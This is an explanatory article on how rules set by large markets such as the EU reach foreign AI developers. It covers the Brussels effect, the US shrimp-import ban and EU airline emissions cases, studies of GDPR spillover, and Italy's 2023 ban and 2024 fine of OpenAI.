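# Extraterritorial AI regulation and the say it gives people outside the developer's country

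## How the rules of a large market reach developers abroad

Extraterritorial AI regulation means rules made in one country, or in a bloc such as the European Union (EU), that change what AI developers do in another. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A model from California might screen job applicants in Lisbon or help somebody break into a hospital's network in Nairobi. People in those cities have no vote in how the company is run or in who governs the country that regulates it. But the company wants to sell to them, and it needs their own governments' permission to do so.

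The *home state* is the country where a developer is based and whose government can command it directly. An *outsider* is a person who is affected by a developer's choices but has no vote in the home state. A *market-access rule* is a condition that a seller must meet before offering a product in a market, and *market leverage* is the influence a state has over a foreign company because the company wants to sell there. Most market-access rules are long-established and uncontroversial. For example, a toy sold in Europe has to meet European toy standards wherever it was made. These rules become contentious when the condition concerns something that happened abroad, such as how somebody felled a tree or trained a model.

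### When a rule counts as extraterritorial

In the broad sense, an *extraterritorial rule* governs conduct outside the territory of the state that made it, or changes such conduct in practice. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, a critique from the standpoint of self-determination, defines extraterritoriality more narrowly as laws that regulate the conduct of people beyond the lawmaking state's borders, whether or not local law also applies to them. A sales condition can arguably fit the broad definition but not the narrow one.

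The legal scholar Joanne Scott named this in-between case *territorial extension* in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014). A link to the territory, such as a sale, triggers the rule, but applying the rule means looking at conduct abroad. For example, the EU's Timber Regulation of 2010 covers businesses that place timber on the European market, but whether the timber is legal depends on whether loggers followed the law of the country where they cut it.

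Scott found that properly extraterritorial EU legislation is extremely rare but that territorial extension is common. She also thought it inaccurate to say that the EU exports its norms this way, since such laws are mostly meant to push other governments to act on problems they have already agreed to tackle. Ryngaert (2015), in *Whither Territoriality?*, adopts her term but is much less comfortable with the practice it describes. He writes that territory, once a shield against interference by other states, now also serves as a sword. A company that needs the European market has little choice about entering it, so the strictest law can displace the law of a state with an equally strong connection to the matter. He has slight reservations even about the timber rule, because a rainforest state may not want anyone to enforce its logging laws. He and Scott agree on how territorial extension works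 but differ on whether a sale in Europe is enough to justify EU regulation of the conduct behind it.

International law does not settle that, and it leaves states plenty of room. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, as Ryngaert recounts, the Permanent Court of International Justice found no general ban on states applying their laws to people and acts abroad. The modern test, according to TLB's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* (2025), a guide from a blog on cross-border litigation, is a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. Two kinds of connection matter most for AI:

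- Territory: the person, thing or act is inside the state.
- Effects: the conduct happens abroad but has a substantial effect inside the state.

In a 2017 competition case against the chipmaker Intel, the EU's top court accepted a version of the effects ground that required a foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect in the EU. TLB's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* points out that Europeans had previously spent decades protesting when American antitrust authorities relied on effects in the same way.

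Several states can have a good claim to regulate the same developer at once, and customary international law has no rule for deciding which claim takes priority. It does separate the power to make a rule from the power to enforce one. The EU may be entitled to write a rule about work done in San Francisco, but that doesn't entitle it to send inspectors there. A market-access rule mostly avoids this problem because the state can enforce it at home by blocking the sale or fining the seller.

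Contracts extend the reach of rules further. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which looks at organisations in four African countries, first considers direct exposure to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A Lagos firm may fall within the Act if a European lender relies on a credit score the firm computes there. But even a firm outside the Act's clear territorial scope can face demands for compliance from a European customer or a multinational parent company, without any contact from a regulator.

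### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, gave the best-known explanation of why a company would follow a state's rules for its own market in other countries too. She set it out in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and expanded it into a book of the same name in 2020. She built on the "California effect", the older observation that manufacturers who had to meet California's strict standards often met them throughout the United States. She claims that market forces alone can turn an EU standard into a global one, without a treaty or any other government's cooperation.

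The Brussels effect is *de facto* when companies apply the EU rule outside Europe although no law there requires it, and *de jure* when other states write similar rules into their own law. Bradford argues that the *de facto* effect tends to lead to the *de jure* one, because exporters that have already paid to meet the European standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals that haven't.

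*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the argument, gives five conditions, four of which determine whether a state can make foreign companies comply at all.

A market's influence on a foreign company depends first on its size, measured by the company's sales there compared with its sales elsewhere. The EU had about 500 million consumers before Britain left, but its rules on recycling scrapped cars barely affected American carmakers, who sold almost nothing there, while Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted.

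The state also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who understand the product and have the power to shut out or fine a seller who breaks the rules. Bradford thought several fast-growing Asian economies had the customers but not yet the institutions.

For its rules to spread, a large market must also have a political preference for strict ones. Companies follow the strictest standard because a product that meets it will usually satisfy the laxer ones as well. Jurisdictions outside Europe can also set that standard. Until the 1980s, the United States led on consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to its rules. If two jurisdictions are each stricter on different points, a company that can't separate its markets may have to meet a combined standard stricter than either government required.

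The rule must also apply to something that can't move away, which economists call an inelastic target. Consumers are one example, because they stay where they live. A steep tax on financial transactions, however, would send the trading to another city, because capital can move.

The fifth condition is that the company finds it hard to divide its product or conduct between markets. This condition decides whether compliance spreads beyond the regulated market. The obstacle may be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, American approval made no difference, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle may also be technical, as when a firm can't easily isolate the data of its European users. Often it is only cost. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals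 law, wherever it sold the product. Where division is easy, companies can limit compliance to the market that requires it. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and an employer who grants European holidays in Europe has no reason to grant them in Texas.

Bradford described the worldwide reach of EU rules as largely an accidental by-product of building a single market at home. The AI Act's reach is harder to see as accidental. On adopting the Act in 2024, the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, announced that it could set a global standard. Žifčák (2026), in *What Happens in Brussels Does Not Stay in Brussels*, also finds an open intention to regulate foreigners in the Act's preamble, which applies the rules to providers (roughly, whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name) wherever they are established. That passage is weaker evidence than the Council's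 announcement, because its stated purpose is to ensure a level playing field inside Europe and protect individuals' rights, and a legislature could want both without caring what the same companies sell elsewhere.

### Comply everywhere, build a separate version, or leave

The company's side of this fits in three symbols. Let P be the profit it expects from a market before paying anything to meet the market's rule. Let G be the full cost of applying the rule everywhere the company sells, and S the full cost of making a separate version for that one market. Complying everywhere leaves it with P − G, a separate version leaves it with P − S, and leaving the market gives it zero. So:

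- if P is below both G and S, the company leaves;
- otherwise it stays, and takes the cheaper of G and S.

Suppose a company would make 400 million euros a year in the regulated market before compliance costs (P). Complying would cost it 60 million a year if it applied the rule worldwide (G), or 90 million if it made a separate version for that market (S). The company applies the rule worldwide, because that leaves it 340 million rather than 310 million. If customers elsewhere dislike the compliant product so much that G rises to 500 million, the company makes a separate version and keeps 310 million, and the rule changes nothing for people outside the regulated market. If a separate version would also require training a second model, raising S to 450 million, the company leaves the market because both ways of complying cost more than the 400 million it would make there.

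Splitting up the two costs shows what drives the result. Both include C, the cost of making the product fit for sale in the regulated market in the first place. G adds E, the cost of extending compliance to the rest of the world, including any sales lost there. S adds D, the cost of duplication, of keeping two versions going:

G = C + E  
S = C + D

C is on both sides, so it drops out of the comparison. A company that stays in the market will comply worldwide when E is smaller than D. In the first example, C could be 50, E 10 and D 40. An expensive duty can therefore spread abroad easily if most of the expense is one-time (a testing laboratory, a documentation system) and extending the benefit costs little. Companies will confine a cheap duty that irritates customers to the state that imposes it. C still affects the decision to leave, and P limits the state's leverage, because a company will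 leave if even the cheapest way of complying costs more than P.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same decision as a tree in which a company first chooses whether to stay or leave, and then whether to offer one version or two. Charlotte Siegmann was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Markus Anderljung at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Their fuller comparison adds that E tends to grow with the size of the market outside Europe, while much of D is a fixed cost, so a company with huge sales elsewhere has more reason to pay for two versions. They estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market.

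The rule also assumes that the state enforces its law. Without enforcement, companies have a fourth option, which is to sell and ignore the law. Companies can also release products later in the strict market than elsewhere, rather than leave it. In an industry with few firms, all of them may adopt the strict standard together, so that none loses customers to a laxer rival. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest this may have happened when Google, Facebook and others applied the EU's 2016 code on online hate speech worldwide.

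### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. They based it on the draft of the AI Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021. The draft put its main burdens on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The Commission thought compliance would add 6–10% to the cost of developing these systems, while estimates in a study it had commissioned went as high as 17%.

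They expected the de facto effect for some parts of the draft and not for others:

| Part of the 2021 draft | Would companies apply it outside Europe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely, where the requirements are new | Multinational firms sell these products in many countries |
| Systems for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see EU compliance as a mark of quality, and on how regional the industry is |
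| Remote biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | Depends on EU rules becoming the accepted standard in contentious uses |
| General-purpose and foundation models | Likely for some | Depends on whether the final Act covers them and whether compliance alters early training |
| Credit scoring, policing, other regional or government uses | Unlikely | Suppliers already build for one country |
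| Notices that a user is dealing with AI | For some, weakly | Cheap to extend, but also cheap to confine to Europe |
| Outright bans | Mostly unlikely | A ban removes a product and leaves no compliant version to sell elsewhere |

The entry on foundation models, the large models on which other products run, rests on an idea they call early forking. Some requirements affect only the outer layer of a product. A developer can add a disclaimer for European users in an afternoon, for example. Others change something near the start of development, such as the data in a model's first round of training. The developer then has to build two separate versions from that point and pay for nearly everything twice, which makes D, as defined above, large. Among the duties on high-risk systems, they thought risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most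 likely to spread.

They expected EU rules to have more de facto effect on American companies than on Chinese ones, because most big Chinese technology firms did not operate abroad and those that did already kept separate products. They thought the Chinese government was more likely than the US federal government to copy the rules, since China had often borrowed from EU law and the US federal government hardly ever had, though individual states such as California might copy them.

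Siegmann and Anderljung also found a weakness in Bradford's account of how the de facto effect leads to the de jure one. There are familiar cases of companies lobbying at home for Californian or American standards they already meet, but the two found only one demonstrated case for EU rules, involving a scheme on environmental management and auditing. They put more weight on governments adopting the European text as a model, and thought its requirements for high-risk systems might become the international "gold standard".

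### Doubts about the forecast

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), Ben Crum of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam doubts that the AI Act will spread abroad the way European privacy law did. His assessment is also a prediction, because the Act was too new for its effects to be measured. His alternative is "experimentalist governance", a theory from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which no jurisdiction sets the rules for the rest. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work.

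Part of his argument is that AI applications are easier to split by country than internet platforms, whose value lies in one connected network. He compares AI applications to plug-ins because a customer can swap one model for another. Carmakers, software firms and other intermediaries already tailor AI to particular buyers, so he thinks a version for Europe costs little. He expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the platform market, with governments among the main customers and able to write their own specifications.

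The other part concerns the Act itself, in which Crum finds few definite standards apart from the bans and some duties of disclosure. Developers document and justify their own choices, and other bodies fill in the technical detail later. The Act also combines two strategies, with national authorities supervising high-risk uses and a central office supervising general-purpose models. Other countries will find the Act hard to copy because its drafters have not decided which direction it should take.

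The divisibility argument is strong for applications but much weaker for the models underneath. A company can make a French edition of a phone app at little cost, but a frontier model comes from one very expensive training process. Following a training rule in only one market would require early forking, which means training a separate model for that market. Siegmann and Anderljung themselves predicted that a rule would spread little if developers could satisfy it by adding a thin layer on top of the product. Their disagreement with Crum is therefore mostly about how early in development a given duty applies, and the answer will differ from one duty to the next.

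Crum's point about procedure seems to count against the de jure effect but in favor of the de facto one. Vague procedural law is a poor template for a foreign parliament, but a company that has set up a process for assessing risk and keeping records for Europe can run its other products through it at small extra cost. Risk assessment and record-keeping are among the duties that the 2022 forecast identified as likely to spread de facto.

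### Influence and permission

Even where the Brussels effect works perfectly, it shows only that companies find compliance cheaper than the alternatives. Bradford speaks of "involuntary incentives", meaning that companies would often prefer another rule but adjust because losing the market would cost more. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) complains that her theory began as a description and became a claim about legitimate rule, with compliance treated as proof that European values deserve to win. This is unfair to her 2014 article, where she says that her purpose is descriptive and declines to discuss whether strict standards are desirable. Still, it is easy to mistake influence for the right to exercise it, and three ideas from political philosophy help to distinguish them.

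*Consent* is permission from someone who could have refused and whose refusal would have counted. A person who only hears about a risk, or who benefits from a precaution someone else chose, has not consented.

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Applied to a frontier model, it might give people in nearly every country a say.

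The *all-subjected principle* holds that everyone who must obey a rule should have a say in it. Under this principle, an engineer in San Francisco who has to follow a European rule should have a say, but a bystander in Nairobi who is affected by an AI model without having to obey any rule gets none.

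## Shrimp imports and airline emissions: two earlier disputes over rules for foreigners

In 1989 the US Congress banned imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets endangered sea turtles. In 2012 the EU began requiring foreign airlines to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to and from Europe. Congress and the EU were both trying to prevent a shared harm, and both used access to their markets to change what foreigners did elsewhere. The shrimp ban is still in force, though the State Department had to rewrite the rules for applying it. The EU gave up most of the airline scheme before any foreign carrier had to hand in a permit for an intercontinental flight.

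### The American ban on shrimp

Sea turtles can drown in shrimp trawlers' nets. A turtle excluder device is a grid inside the net with an opening that lets them escape. Rules from 1987, in full effect by 1990, made the device standard on US shrimp trawlers. The import ban, known as Section 609, put similar pressure on foreign fleets from 1991. It allowed in wild-caught shrimp only from countries that the State Department certified each year, either because their fishing posed no threat to turtles or because their governments ran a protection programme comparable to the US one.

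At first the department applied the ban only to fourteen countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to equip their boats. In December 1995, in a case brought by the environmental group Earth Island Institute, an American trade court ordered it to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996, which left all the other exporters four months. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where India said it had about 47,000 mechanised nets.

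WTO members may not ordinarily ban one another's goods. Article XX of the main treaty on trade in goods lists exceptions, including one for conserving "exhaustible natural resources". The article's opening clause prohibits members from applying any excepted measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

A panel ruled in May 1998 that a ban like this could never qualify, because it made access to the American market depend on other countries adopting American policy. The WTO's Appellate Body overturned that ruling in October. Its report, *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), reasoned that such conditions are a common feature of the measures Article XX exists to permit, so ruling them all out would leave the exceptions with almost nothing to cover. The Appellate Body counted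 turtles as an exhaustible resource because a living species can die out. It found that the United States had a sufficient connection to the turtles because all five species at issue also occur in American waters. It declined to decide whether a state could use the exception to protect something with no such connection.

So the aim of the ban could qualify. The United States lost because of how it had applied the ban.

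### What the United States had to change

The State Department issued new guidelines in 1999 without changing the statute. Malaysia challenged the result and lost in the WTO's second appeal report in 2001. Together, the two rulings set out what a state must do before and while it bars foreign goods on such grounds.

The regulating country has to make a serious attempt at an agreement, and to try about equally hard with every country affected. The United States had negotiated a sea turtle convention with Latin American countries, but it proposed nothing to the four complainants until after the worldwide ban had begun. In 2001 Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not just negotiate in good faith. Otherwise, it said, any country could offer to negotiate over its own standard and then impose that standard when the talks failed. The WTO's Appellate Body answered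 that a duty to conclude an agreement would give every negotiating country a veto. It asked instead for comparable effort, resources and energy in each set of talks. By then the United States had joined and helped pay for negotiations among Indian Ocean and South-East Asian states, which produced a draft memorandum in July 2000. The Appellate Body found this sufficient, provided the efforts continued. Malaysia's worry was still fair, and the panel that first heard its complaint admitted that "serious good faith efforts" would be hard to test in practice.

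The importing state also has to leave room for other ways of achieving its aim. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that American officials accepted only programmes that were essentially the same as their own. They turned away shrimp caught with approved turtle devices if the country of origin had no certificate, and the Appellate Body inferred that they cared more about changing foreign law than about turtles. That inference is a little harsh, because judging each shipment separately would let a fleet fit the devices only on the boats that supply America, which would protect turtles much less. Under the 1999 guidelines a country could qualify with any programme "comparable in effectiveness", with or without the devices. Malaysia objected that it had no shrimp trawlers and that its turtles died in nets meant for fish. The Appellate Body replied that American officials could consider this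 under the guidelines if Malaysia applied for a certificate, which it had not done.

Finally, the countries affected must get a hearing. Under the old procedure, an applicant country had no formal chance to answer arguments against it, received no written decision or reasons, and had no right of appeal. A rejected country found out when its name was missing from a published list. The new guidelines required the State Department to tell a government why its application seemed likely to fail, suggest how to address the problems, and invite more evidence.

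These protections belong to exporting governments. A trawler owner in Kerala gets a hearing in Washington only if Indian officials ask for one, and neither the owner nor the officials can vote on how many turtle deaths are acceptable.

### The ban after the rulings

The State Department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) shows that the ban is still enforced under the 1999 guidelines. It certifies twelve countries for having comparable turtle programmes, and none of the four complainants is among them. Eight of the twelve belong to the original group of fourteen, which received the three-year adjustment period and most of the American technical help. Those countries also tend to be close to the American market, so it's hard to tell how much the gentler treatment contributed to their certification.

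Enforcement was weak for a long time. India has never had a certificate, yet American importers bought about 6.7 million pounds of its wild-caught shrimp in 2022, according to the Southern Shrimp Alliance's *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026). By 2025 the figure had fallen to 107,000 pounds. The alliance represents American shrimpers who compete with these imports, and it lobbied for the money that pays for enforcement, but its figures come from official trade data. It also quotes India's commerce ministry, which in its 2025–2026 report counted 14 trials of turtle devices at sea and described a subsidy to help pay for them. The pressure seems to have started working on India about 25 years after the legal argument ended. Exporters can also avoid the ban by selling farmed shrimp, which is exempt.

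### Charging a flight for its whole route

The EU's emissions trading system began in 2005 with power stations and factories. The EU caps total emissions and issues allowances up to that cap, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit, and those that run short can buy more from companies with spare allowances. A 2008 directive extended the system to European and foreign airlines from 1 January 2012, covering almost every commercial flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport.

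An airline calculated how many allowances it owed by multiplying the tonnes of jet fuel it had burned by 3.15, so a flight that used 80 tonnes needed 252 allowances. The American airlines that later went to court estimated that, on a flight from San Francisco to London, 29% of emissions occurred over the United States, 37% over Canada, 25% over the high seas and 9% in EU airspace. The EU counted emissions from the whole flight, which makes the scheme an example of what Scott calls territorial extension.

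The sums involved were modest. The EU gave airlines 85% of their allowances free in 2012, and the European Commission estimated that a one-way ticket would cost €2 to €12 more. But airline trade groups talked of a €20 billion bill by the end of the decade.

The directive also allowed for equivalent programmes, as in the shrimp case. The EU could exempt flights arriving from a country that took comparable measures of its own.

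### Case C-366/10

The Air Transport Association of America and American, Continental and United Airlines challenged the scheme in the English courts, which referred the legal questions to the EU's top court. The airlines argued that the EU was regulating other countries' airspace, that the allowances amounted to a tax on fuel, and that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had left aviation to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body. The British government replied that anyone who wants to land in the EU has to obey its rules, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *EU Court upholds greenhouse gas scheme against US airlines challenge* (2012).

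The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) upheld the scheme on 21 December 2011. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties, the court found that the scheme applied only to aircraft that were in a member state when they arrived or departed, so it didn't violate other states' sovereignty over their airspace or the freedom to fly over the high seas. Because the planes were on EU territory, the EU could require airlines to meet its conditions in order to operate commercially there. The court added that pollution from elsewhere can affect Europe, and that EU law applies in full to a plane at a European airport even if some of its pollution occurs outside the EU.

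The court rejected the tax argument because an airline's cost depended on the market price of allowances and on how many it received free, not on a fixed charge per litre of fuel. On the discrimination claim, FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, quoted the court's finding that treating all flights alike was consistent with the Open Skies Agreement, the air transport treaty between the EU and the United States. The court also held, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, that the parties to the Kyoto Protocol could meet their obligations in the manner and at the speed they agreed on. The airlines could not rely on such a loose commitment to have an EU law struck down.

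The ruling gave foreign governments little reason to drop their objections. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation, gives each state exclusive sovereignty over its airspace, but the court did not test the directive against it because the EU itself is not a party, although its member states are. The court reviewed the directive under unwritten international law only for manifest errors. It was also the EU's own court, whereas both sides in the shrimp dispute had agreed in advance to accept the WTO's judgment.

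### The objections and the EU's retreat

The United States objected to the EU acting alone on flights that were mostly outside Europe, and wanted ICAO to handle the matter. The EU scheme treated a Chinese airline exactly like a German one, which helped the EU in court. China and India shared the American objection and also thought this equal treatment was unfair, because climate treaties had asked rich countries to act first.

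In February 2012 more than twenty countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and drew up a list of possible countermeasures. China forbade its airlines to join the scheme without government permission, and India told its carriers not to submit their emissions data. Most of the world's airlines reported their data that spring, but eight Chinese and two Indian carriers refused. China also held up orders for dozens of Airbus jets. Airbus and several large European airlines then wrote to their own governments to warn of a trade war.

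The US Congress passed the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act, which President Obama signed on 27 November 2012. It allowed the transport secretary to bar American airlines from taking part in the EU scheme if that was in the public interest. An airline under such an order would have had to break either American or European law on every flight to Europe.

The Commission had already given way on 12 November, when it proposed to "stop the clock" for flights between Europe and the rest of the world to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure. The EU has since renewed the exemption several times. Under the 2023 renewal, the exemption ran to the end of 2026, and the scheme would cover departing flights again if the global measure proved too weak.

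In October 2016, ICAO's members agreed on that measure, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). It requires airlines to pay for emission cuts elsewhere to make up for growth in emissions above a baseline.

| | EU scheme as designed | EU scheme after the retreat | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | To, from and within Europe | Mainly within Europe | International flights between participating states: about 130 volunteers up to 2026, most others from 2027 |
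| Emissions covered | About 220 million tonnes a year in 2004–2006 | About 53 million tonnes in 2013 and 68 million in 2019 | Only growth above the baseline |
| Limit | 97% of the 2004–2006 average in 2012, then 95% | The same approach, for fewer flights | 2019 emissions for 2021–2023, then 85% of them |
| Penalty | €100 for each missing tonne, and possibly a flying ban | The same | Left to each state |

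Suppose an airline emitted 100 tonnes a year on routes between Europe and the United States in the mid-2000s, and 150 tonnes in both 2019 and 2024. The EU's original rules for 2013 to 2020 would have required 150 allowances a year. The airline would have received about 78 of them free (82% of 95) and bought the other 72. Under CORSIA, it had nothing to offset for 2021 to 2023, because the pandemic kept international aviation below its 2019 level. For 2024, if the whole industry was back at that level, the airline had to offset 15% of its emissions, or 22.5 tonnes.

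An offset is also less certain to cut emissions than an EU allowance. An airline that buys an allowance takes it out of a fixed total, so someone else has to emit a tonne less. An offset pays for a project, such as protecting a forest, that might have gone ahead anyway. But CORSIA will eventually cover routes that neither start nor end in Europe, which the EU scheme could not.

### Did the pressure work?

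Those who think the EU's scheme worked as a threat can point to the dates. The Kyoto Protocol gave ICAO responsibility for international aviation emissions in 1997, but ICAO set no binding limit on them over the next decade. Within a year of the EU's suspension, ICAO's members had promised a global scheme by 2016, and they met that deadline. The airlines' world association endorsed a single global offsetting scheme in 2013, when the alternative was a return of the European one. Even the American law of 2012 required officials to negotiate a worldwide approach. After the ruling, Martin Wagner of the environmental law group Earthjustice argued in a statement carried by the Center for Biological Diversity that Europe had to take the lead because American airlines were avoiding their share of the work.

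The opposite view is that retaliation defeated the scheme and the negotiation disguised the EU's retreat. The EU lost about three-quarters of the emissions it had meant to regulate. The objectors got the forum they had wanted from the start, and the rule that came out of it was much weaker. China, India and Russia didn't join even the weaker rule during its voluntary years.

The numbers support the second view on the agreement's substance, but the dates support the first on whether there would have been an agreement at all. ICAO probably would not have acted by 2016 without the threat, although the Paris climate agreement of 2015 must have helped. But the EU had already withdrawn the threat once, and it became less credible each time the EU renewed the exemption, which probably weakened the terms.

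The shrimp ban lasted and the airline scheme mostly didn't because of who objected to them, not because of their legal merit. The EU had spent years in talks at ICAO, offered an exemption for equivalent measures and treated all carriers alike, which is arguably more than the United States had done when it extended its shrimp ban in 1996. But Malaysia had no aircraft orders to hold back and could not put American companies in legal jeopardy at home, while China and the United States could put that kind of pressure on Europe. A similar dispute has since arisen over carbon-intensive goods. In October 2026, the United States opened an inquiry into the EU's charge on importing them, which it calls a discriminatory trade rule, as Pacheco (2026) reported in *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers*.

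## European privacy law and foreign technology companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, before using anyone's personal data, and it lets people see, correct or delete what the company holds about them. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Bradford considers privacy one of the strongest cases of the Brussels effect. Researchers have also tested the effect more thoroughly in privacy than in any other area, with mixed results.

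### Which foreign companies the GDPR covers

The GDPR applies to any data handling connected with an office in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere. Article 3(2) extends it to companies without an EU office if they do either of two things:

- offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not those people pay;
- monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, as far as that behaviour takes place there.

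A shop in Ohio that sells to people in Lyon has to follow the GDPR for those customers, but not for its customers in Cleveland. The GDPR can also cover a company that has never had a European customer if it monitors the behavior of people in the EU.

Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates this legal reach from the voluntary adoption that Bradford describes. If the Ohio shop deletes a Lyon customer's data on request, it is only obeying the law, but if it does the same for a customer in Cleveland, whom the GDPR doesn't protect, that may be an example of the Brussels effect.

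Some companies withdrew from Europe rather than comply. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* were among the American newspapers that blocked European visitors when the law took effect. An American regional paper earns very little from readers in Europe, so even a modest compliance cost can exceed the profit from them. The blocking cut Europeans off from some news without giving Americans any more privacy.

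### What companies promised Americans

In the spring of 2018, Google and Facebook announced privacy policies meant to satisfy the GDPR and applied them worldwide. Many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect. To find out whether less prominent companies had done the same, the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019 for *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022). He tracked the changes with text-analysis software and coded a sample by hand.

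A large share of American services rewrote their privacy policies around the time the GDPR took effect, but only a small minority gave all users terms that complied with it. Some had separate policies for Europeans and Americans and changed the European one much more. Others had a single policy for all users but stated that the new rights belonged only to people in the EU. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm".

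Two law professors at New York University, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), seem to have found the opposite. For *Filling the Void*, they hand-coded privacy policies from companies' American and European websites and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. The sample was 177 firms from a range of markets, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two. They also found that companies were more likely to offer Americans the protections that were cheap to provide.

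The two findings can both be true, because a company can show everybody the same document and still grant the right of deletion only to Europeans, as Frankenreiter saw many companies do. So 75% of companies may well have one policy for everybody while far fewer give everybody the full set of rights. The 75% figure also doesn't measure compliance, because Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that companies did not fully comply even in the EU.

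The researchers disagree about why some companies extended European privacy protections worldwide. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think their results fit Bradford's explanation, that companies do this to avoid the cost of running two standards. Frankenreiter doubts that this cost explains much, even for the companies that made the change. He thinks some wanted good publicity or a reputation for protecting privacy. His doubt seems right for rights written into a privacy policy, since a company can exclude Americans with one sentence. Answering Americans' deletion requests, however, would take staff and software.

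The best predictor in the New York study was whether a company had an office in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European colleagues persuade the American side of the firm to take the GDPR seriously, and that in-house lawyers talk to one another. Legal uncertainty is another possible explanation. Frankenreiter notes that the exact limits of the GDPR's rule on EU offices are unclear. A cautious lawyer might extend European terms to Americans in case the law already required it, which would be legal compliance rather than a market effect.

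### What their websites did

A company's privacy policy can misdescribe what the company does. Facebook said in April 2018 that it would use face recognition only for people who turned it on. According to a 2019 US government complaint cited by Frankenreiter, Europeans did have to turn it on, but it was on automatically for many Americans. Smaller companies often break the rules too. Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone tested 535 websites with simulated visits from different regions and found widespread violations of privacy laws, including those of the EU and California.

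Even a sincere promise to extend European privacy terms to users elsewhere protects them less if no regulator can enforce it. An American who gets European terms from an American company usually can't take a complaint to a European authority. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also switched the provider of its service to users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one. Those users could have benefited from the stricter law through the European subsidiary, and some commentators think Facebook made the change mainly to rule out European enforcement on their behalf.

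When someone opens a web page, their browser often also contacts outside companies, such as advertising networks, and researchers can record these requests with a program. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) recorded them on more than 110,000 websites, from twelve months before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites substantially reduced their contact with outside technology providers, including sites that the GDPR did not legally bind.

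This is probably the best evidence that the GDPR changed how companies treat people outside Europe, but it is limited. Outsiders can't directly see whether Article 3(2) covers a given site, so the researchers had to infer it from signs such as its domain name. Six months is also too short to tell whether the trackers stayed away.

A later comparison suggests the opposite. Researchers loaded the same popular websites from virtual machines in ten places, including Germany, Spain, India, South Africa and California. On 525 of these sites, visitors from EU countries encountered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visitors elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. These sites clearly treated people differently by location.

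The size of the websites may explain the difference. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* found especially large changes on less popular sites, while the ten-location comparison covered popular ones. A large site can spread the fixed cost of a European version over millions of visitors, while the owner of a small site is more likely to remove a tracker for everyone. If that is right, the Brussels effect in privacy is weakest at the companies that handle the most data, with a few well-known exceptions.

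### The ban on ChatGPT and the fine that followed

These studies mostly concern companies that were willing to adjust to the GDPR in some way. European regulators have also used the GDPR against three AI companies that were less prepared for it or denied that it applied. The results depended on whether the company had something to lose in Europe and whether a regulator could keep its product out.

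OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to comply with Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which could stop ChatGPT from operating in the country. ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023, less than two months after OpenAI began selling subscriptions. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access from the country. OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if the company made specified changes. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April with fuller privacy notices, an age check and a form that let people in Europe object to the use of their data in training.

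The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal ground for training on personal data before it started, had not informed people properly, had no system for checking users' ages and had failed to report the breach to the Garante. It also found that OpenAI had not run a publicity campaign the Garante ordered in 2023, and it required the company to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

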